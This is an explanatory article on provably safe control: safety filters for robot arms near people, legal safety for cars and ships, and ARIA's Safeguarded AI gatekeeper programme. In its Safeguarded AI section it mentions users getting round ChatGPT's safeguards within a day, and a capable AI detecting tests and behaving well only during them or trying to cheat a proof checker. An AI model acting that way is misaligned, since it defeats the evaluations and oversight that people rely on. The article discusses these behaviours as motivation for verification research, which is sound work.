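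The safety backup brakes the arm to a standstill along its planned path. As in model predictive shielding, the arm carries out each short piece of motion only if it could still brake safely afterwards. Here, braking safely means that none of the arm's capsules overlaps any of the person's before the arm stops.

In normal operation, each joint accelerates or brakes at no more than 2 rad/s², to protect the machinery. Thumm and Althoff allow the backup to brake at up to 10 rad/s², the physical limit. With their other settings, a joint moving at the top speed of 2 rad/s then stops in about 0.23 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds under the normal limits. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers 45 cm in the shorter time and 2.3 m in the longer one, so hard braking lets the robot arm work much closer to people.

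### Passive safety

The filter guarantees passive safety, which here means that the arm has stopped before a person can touch it. It cannot prevent someone from walking into the stationary arm.

Thumm and Althoff tested their safety filter only in simulation, with a motion-capture recording of a person who walks to the table and uses a wrench. They varied the person's position by up to 20 cm and the starting time by up to a second. When the arm had to reach random targets, the agent without a filter caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the filtered agent caused none. Both reached about 65% of their targets. Roughly 10% of the filtered agent's episodes ended when the simulated person walked into the stationary arm, which doesn't violate passive safety. Real people would probably walk into the arm less often, because they can react to it and a recording can't.

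In a second task, the person blocked the arm's shortest path. The unfiltered agent still collided in about 25% of episodes late in training and never learned to get past the person, while the filtered agent learned to go around them.

Passive safety is only useful if standing still is safe. It isn't always safe in a simulated navigation task from *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), where the robot must press the correct one of several buttons. The correct button becomes a wrong one as soon as the robot touches it, so a robot that has stopped there is breaking a rule. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff therefore had to leave the buttons out of the filter's safety condition. Their filtered agents never hit an obstacle, but they did press wrong buttons.

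### How often the filter intervenes

Thumm, Pelat and Althoff also counted emergency stops in a simulated task with an arm and a person. The filter intervened in 2.5% of the agent's steps, or ten steps in a full 400-step episode, and in up to 7.5% early in training.

Their remedy is to check the agent's whole action in advance, together with the braking manoeuvre that would follow it. If the action would lead to an emergency stop, the system tries random alternatives or moves the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. Either method reduced interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance. The safety proof doesn't depend on this advance check, because the original filter still checks the motion.

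Penalties for interventions were less reliable. In the button task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent avoid the filter above all else. The group also ran its trained agents on a real arm, but only as a video demonstration, so all these figures come from simulation.

### Contact with limited energy

A robot arm that must stop before anyone can touch it spends much of its time standing still when people work beside it. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) therefore redefine failure so that their filter, SARA shield, allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is too low to injure the part of the body it might hit.

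The limit depends on whether the arm could trap the person against a table, a wall or another part of itself. For a sharp edge that hits a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it can move away. With an effective mass of 4.26 kg, as in one of the tests, these limits correspond to speeds of about 10 and 42 cm/s. SARA shield uses the reachable spaces to rule out trapping wherever it can, so that the arm may move at the higher speed.

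Six people carried out five tasks for three minutes each beside a stationary robot, while cameras recorded their movements. The researchers then simulated how much of its planned motion the arm would have completed under different rules.

| Rule | Share of planned motion completed | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | yes |
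| Never move faster than 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | no |
| Stop before any contact is possible | 59.2% | yes |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as trapping | 82.3% | yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | yes |

The second rule comes from an industrial standard, but Thumm and colleagues point out that a sharp tool can cause injury even at 0.25 m/s. With a person working next to it, a real arm completed 93.7% of its planned motion under SARA shield and 55.9% under the rule of stopping before contact. These results are close to the simulated ones, although this time the person could react to the moving robot.

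To check the forces, the researchers let the arm press a certified measuring device five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The researchers entered the person's position by hand, so the tests covered the link between speed and force but not the cameras.

In another test the arm struck a pendulum, and the height of the swing showed that the energy the pendulum received was also below the limits. Conservation of energy implies that the pendulum cannot receive more energy than the robot had. The paper wrongly infers the reverse, that the robot cannot have had more energy than the pendulum. The test therefore does not show that the robot's own energy was below the limit.

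Some of the remaining assumptions concern people. The filter uses body measurements that 95% of people do not exceed, and someone has to inform it when an unusually large person works nearby. Some of the limits for sharp tools assume that human skin behaves like the skin of an animal's dewclaw. The proof also assumes that nobody actively moves into harmful contact, because the energy calculation includes the robot's speed but not the person's.

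The recordings total 90 minutes. Even if a filter made no mistakes in 90 minutes of real work, its error rate could be as high as two per hour, at 95% confidence. Laboratory sessions this short cannot replace a long deployment record, so the case for safety depends mostly on the proof and on how well engineers have measured its assumptions.

### Sensing error, delay and the time between checks

The 2022 filter assumed the arm follows its planned path exactly. SARA shield includes bounds on the tracking error, the error in the person's measured position and the measurement delay. Each bound enlarges the space the arm must treat as occupied.

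Suppose the cameras can be wrong by 2 cm, their data arrive 50 milliseconds late and the arm needs 0.25 seconds to stop. SARA shield assumes that people approach at no more than 1.6 m/s. By the time the arm has stopped, a hand may be up to 50 cm from its last measured position: 2 cm from camera error, 8 cm from movement during the delay and 40 cm from movement while the arm stops. If the delay were really 150 milliseconds, the hand could have moved 16 cm further than the filter calculated. The proof would no longer apply, and the filter could not detect the error from its own calculation.

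The time between checks has the same effect. The filter on the real arm checked 166.7 times per second, so a hand could move about 1 cm between checks. If it checked only when the agent chose a new action, every 0.2 seconds, the hand could move 32 cm. A faster filter can therefore be less restrictive, even with the same agent.

Between two checks, the arm's path may also curve away from the straight line between the calculated positions. If a point accelerates by at most a, it deviates by at most a(Δt)²/8, where Δt is the time between the positions. At 10 m/s², this is 5 cm for an interval of 0.2 seconds, but only 0.02 mm for 4 milliseconds. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff enlarge the robot's capsules by this amount in their navigation tasks. This margin accounts for motion between checks, which PS2-RL's constraints do not cover.

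A check must also finish on time. In simulation, SARA shield took 0.41 milliseconds per check on average, far less than the 6 milliseconds available on the real arm. An occasional check could still exceed that limit, and the arm would then have to brake.

Hidden objects are harder to account for. In the navigation tasks, the simulated laser scanner could not detect anything behind obstacles, and assuming that every hidden area might contain a moving object would have made the filter more restrictive. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff instead gave the filter the exact position of every obstacle, which a real robot would not have.

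### Braking without leaving the path

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applies the braking filter to diffusion policies, neural networks that generate a short sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. These policies learn by imitating human demonstrations instead of by trial and error. They often fail in situations the demonstrations did not include, and a filter that pushes the arm aside can easily create such a situation.

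The PACS filter only slows or stops the arm along the policy's path. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm doesn't give it unfamiliar inputs. In three simulated tasks with a moving obstacle, the policy succeeded in 91% of runs without a filter, 4% with a control barrier function and about 70% with PACS. A test without the safety check, apparently with the rest of PACS still in place, also averaged 70%. If the rest of PACS was in place, the loss came from the way it turns actions into smooth motion, not from the safety check.

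Römer and colleagues also used PACS on a real robot that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and fed someone with a fork. They report a 37% higher success rate than with reactive filters. Feeding and handing over objects require contact, so they used energy limits for these tasks. The filter ran 1,000 checks per second, and its guarantee depends on assumptions much like those of SARA shield.

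### Legal safety on roads and at sea

Passive safety is too weak for traffic, where a car stopped in a fast lane may cause an accident. Requiring protection against everything other drivers could physically do is too strict, because any oncoming car on a narrow road could swerve at the last moment, and a car held to that requirement could never drive there.

Legal safety assumes that other drivers obey traffic rules. The filter must prevent every collision that could happen under that assumption, but a collision that another driver causes by breaking the rules doesn't count as a violation. The model is deliberately not conformant, since real drivers do break rules. The guarantee is about who is at fault, and it doesn't limit how many accidents the car will have.

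*Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) adapts model predictive shielding in this way and calls the result safety "modulo fault". Eighteen people steered with a keyboard while sharing the road with a simulated robot. The researchers set the filter's limits aggressively, based on simulated humans, so the robot could reach its goal. They write that more conservative limits, tuned to real drivers, could ensure safety in practice, which implies the limits they used did not guarantee it. They also changed the backup so the robot no longer stopped in the middle of a junction. Both versions were always safe in that test, but only the new one respected the no-stopping zone.

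Ships have traffic rules too. When the paths of two motor vessels cross, for example, one has to give way and the other should hold its course. A filter therefore has to track the kind of encounter and the resulting duties, as well as the distance. *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) expresses such rules in temporal logic and uses them to restrict a learning agent on the open sea.

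Krasowski's thesis, which also covers cars, confirms the guarantees in numerical experiments and tests two of its general methods on hardware to show that they run fast enough. Running fast enough is necessary on a real vehicle, but it doesn't show that the model is conformant. She notes that a model of the vehicle itself is often available or can be estimated from recorded trajectories, while the future movements of other road users are much less certain.

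### An emergency swerve on a slippery road

Braking alone cannot prevent a collision when a car is too close to an obstacle to stop. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* studies this case with a simulated car on a slippery road, where the tyres' grip is limited to about 0.3 times the car's weight. The car can slow by at most 3 m/s², so it needs about 38 m to stop from 15 m/s. The obstacle's centre is 40 m along the road, and the car and the obstacle are each 5 m long. If the car's centre starts at 0 m, the gap between them is only about 35 m, so the car has to steer around the obstacle without skidding.

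Five professional drivers performed more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres in a production car. A neural network trained on the recordings learned a safety value that combines the distance to the obstacle with the car's stability. A second network then learned to steer in simulation, with a cost for leaving the learned safe set.

This method has no hard guarantee. Nobody has verified the learned safety value, and its discounting can make states look safe when failure is already unavoidable. The constraint also limits only the average cost per run, to 1, which is the cost of a single step far outside the learned safe set. In simulation, the policy avoided the obstacle and reached its target with all ten random seeds. If that means one run per seed, the result rules out only failure rates above about 26%. A version whose cost depended only on the current distance and stability also avoided every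 collision, but it reached the target in only 70% of runs. Looking ahead therefore seems to have helped the car recover after the swerve.

The researchers then tested the policy in the real car at about 15 m/s, with its electronic stability control switched off. They compared the policy with a controller that plans a path around the obstacle and follows it.

| Measurement on the real car | Learned policy | Planned path |
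|---|---|---|
| Highest sideways speed | 0.67 m/s | 1.24 m/s |
| Fastest rotation | 15.5° per second | 32.1° per second |
| Largest steering angle | 5.0° | 11.3° |

The learned policy kept the car steadier with less steering, on a surface whose grip was not perfectly even. It also scored better on the learned safety value, but that is weaker evidence because the policy was trained using the same measure. The published measurements cover one comparison, in which the obstacle was stationary, so they show that the policy can work on a real car but not how often it would fail.

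## The Safeguarded AI proposal to give advanced AI such guarantees

The water tank, the car and the robot arm each have one job, and engineers can write down most of what could go wrong. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes the same kind of guarantees for AI systems that may one day be more capable than people. Dalrymple, Skalse and their 15 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, worry that such systems could cause catastrophic harm and that tests alone cannot rule this out.

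David Dalrymple, the first author, also designed a research programme to test the idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, has run it since 2024 as Safeguarded AI, with £59 million in funding.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system by three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. In the example of the car in front of the wall, the car's equations of motion are the world model, the condition d ≥ 0 is the safety specification, and KeYmaera X is the verifier.

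The paper ranks the options for each part by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained black-box simulator to a model proven to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want, which nobody expects soon. One system can mix levels, for example with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users.

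A "guarantee" here can be a proof that no violation can occur, a proven bound on the probability of one, or an estimate that would become correct if the verifier ran forever. Dalrymple and colleagues rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10 and require at least level 8 for a strong guarantee, because verifiers at that level or above have a known bound on their error after a finite time. ARIA's programme also accepted level 7, which has no such bound.

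The proof also inherits any error in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy with a safety proof for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that makes one decision per second and a model with ε of one in a million, this lower bound is 92% for one day and 7% for thirty days. The actual probability of safety may be far higher, since many modelling errors do no harm, but the proof doesn't show that.

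### The gatekeeper in ARIA's original thesis

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, calls the arrangement a "gatekeeper". It is not the filter of the same name that Kim and colleagues compare with model predictive shielding. Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses frontier models, the most capable general AI systems available, for three jobs:

1. They help human experts write the world model and the specification in a formal language that people can audit.
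2. They search for proofs, which a small, formally verified program then checks.
3. One of them becomes the raw material for the controller. Further training, pruning or distillation turns it into a network that the verifier can handle.

The network in charge would therefore be a specialised policy for one task, such as balancing an electricity grid, rather than the general model it came from. Its guarantee would cover a limited period.

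The thesis also calls for a backup policy, which takes over when the verifier can't establish that the main policy is safe. The backup may perform worse at the task, but it must have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. In some versions the verifier checks decisions in real time, which avoids proving every case in advance. Runtime monitors would also compare sensor data with the assumptions behind the proof, as ModelPlex does for the car.

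Most of this uses methods from provably safe reinforcement learning. For real-time checking, Dalrymple cites the black-box simplex architecture of Mehmood and colleagues (2022), which is similar to model predictive shielding. For training, he cites the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues (2018) and Yang and colleagues (2023), and Trainify, which turns a verifier's counterexamples into extra training data.

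He also cites Žikelić and colleagues (2023) on reach-avoid supermartingales, which can bound the risk of a system with random disturbances. The idea is to find a function of the state that is never negative and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. If the function starts at 1 and is at least 100 in every failure state, the chance of ever reaching failure is at most 1%. The full method also requires the expected value to keep falling until the system reaches its target. A neural network can supply the function, and a verifier then checks that it has these properties.

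Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply turn off the controller of a moving car, so the backup must bring the system to a safe state. A grid operator could perhaps return to the rules it uses today. The equivalent of braking is much less clear for an agent that has already sent an email or published code.

### A bound that does not require trusting the network

Developers now assess frontier models mainly by testing them. Dalrymple objects that a test can reveal a problem, but finding none is weak evidence of safety, because users will try prompts that nobody tested and will build the model into larger programs. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. A more capable system might detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

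A proof covers every situation in the world model, including those that no tester thought of. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of the plan that he published as davidad, Dalrymple says that model checking could rule out misaligned behaviour entirely, relative to the specification, whether it came from deception or a badly learned goal.

The AI that finds the proof doesn't need to be trusted either. Finding a proof may be very difficult, but a few hundred lines of code can check it. If the AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof. The AI can therefore affect how long verification takes but not whether its result is correct.

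An alternative is to make the network itself understandable and prove its safety directly. Dalrymple and colleagues say this could be easier or harder than building an understandable world model, depending on the domain. It might be harder because a good policy can be much more complex than a world model. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down how to play like a grandmaster. They also see a political benefit in a written specification, since regulators and the public can read and debate it.

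The proof checker removes the need to trust the frontier models only in their search for proofs. The models also help draft the world model and the specification, where no proof checker can detect an omission, so human auditors have to find it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions. She adds that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

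### Modelling people

A powerful AI system would affect people, markets and institutions, and nobody has a conformant model of those. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to build an accurate and understandable model of human behaviour. They suggest instead modelling a person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them.

Thumm and Althoff's filter for a robot arm already works this way, since it assumes only a top speed for people's movements. This is enough because the hazard is physical contact and the arm can stop. There is no comparable limit on how people react to an AI system's advice. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, the verifier will reject almost every message, but if someone narrows the set of reactions, the guarantee depends on that person's judgement. Designers of self-driving cars face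 the same choice, which is why they often settle for legal safety.

Dalrymple proposes combining probabilities with worst cases by using credal sets. The model gives each event a range of probabilities, and the guarantee must hold for the worst case within those ranges. Interval MDPs, which robust shields use, are a simple example. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis* (2025) learns interval MDPs from samples of a nonlinear system and computes controllers with probably approximately correct guarantees. Dalrymple's reference list includes no paper devoted to interval MDPs, but they show on a small scale what he wants for much larger models. The ranges must be wide enough to include the true probabilities and narrow enough that some useful policy can still be proven safe. Nobody has shown that both are possible for a model of a society.

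Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models can exist. This second reply is weaker, because a plan can succeed with a model that is right about one course of events, while a safety proof needs a model that covers all of them. Humans might also be unable to audit the AI's model.

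Critics also doubt the cost estimate. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie report his view that the world model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One commenter found this very implausible and doubted that the method could prove even a robot factory safe. Another asked about undiscovered software flaws. If an agent can run code, the world model must either describe verified computers or allow for the code doing anything.

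The programme responded by starting with narrow domains. Dalrymple looked for applications that scientists already understand in principle, that don't depend too sensitively on their starting conditions, and that are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. Early candidates included electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Such domains are far easier to model, but this approach provides no guarantee for general-purpose assistants.

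Dalrymple hoped that narrow uses would still be valuable enough to change how governments and companies behave. He argued that if guaranteed systems could deliver more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI and make the world safe for superhuman agents within 15 years, the main players might agree to use the most powerful AI only in this form.

### Specifying harm

Harm is harder to specify than the position of a wall because it has no exact definition. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work until a capable system optimises against it and finds cases where it differs from actual harm.

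The original thesis proposes a counterfactual specification, which limits the probability that someone is injured who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Unlike membership in a failure set, this condition can't be checked from the present state alone. The verifier has to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise, so the specification relies even more on the world model.

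Defenders reply that safety doesn't require a full account of human values. Kolly and Segerie relay Dalrymple's analogy that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects people's hearing, whatever music they like. Similarly, rules against crossing certain boundaries, such as a person's body, might prevent violence and pandemics without settling ethical questions. Dalrymple thinks such rules could be enough for a limited time, while researchers look for something better. Kolly and Segerie worry about relying on an incomplete set of rules for decades, since a system with great influence could do damage that the rules don't cover.

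Specifications are also easier to write for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision exactly even though they can't define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly. But a proof about the whole system still needs to account for recognition errors, as with VSRL's object detector.

### From safe controllers to verification tools

The programme originally had three areas: tools for writing models and checking proofs, machine learning to train the verifiable controllers, and applications. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning award while it was choosing a team. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary skills without a dedicated team, and that he would probably have selected none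 of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to the tools area.

According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second round of application projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes, and let the existing ones finish. ARIA had hoped to show a safer way to deploy powerful AI before developers made dangerous capabilities openly available, and it concluded that this hope had failed. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director.

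Ammann's second reason for the change is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. It now aims to build open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and scientific models. Its first focus is cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

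Software suits formal proof better than society does, because a program is already a formal object. Ammann points to HACMS, an American defence research programme whose verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter. Proving large systems correct used to take too much human labour, but AI may change that. Some modelling problems remain even for software, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

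Ammann still describes the original design as one form that later applications in energy or transport might take. It has a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for all three together. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

ARIA features one application result, from SAILS, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising uses. It is now developing products with industrial partners, but ARIA reports no controller with a proven safety bound from this work. The cancelled machine-learning award was meant to produce such a controller in simulation and show that it outperformed uncertified ones. That would have been the programme's most direct test of the gatekeeper idea.
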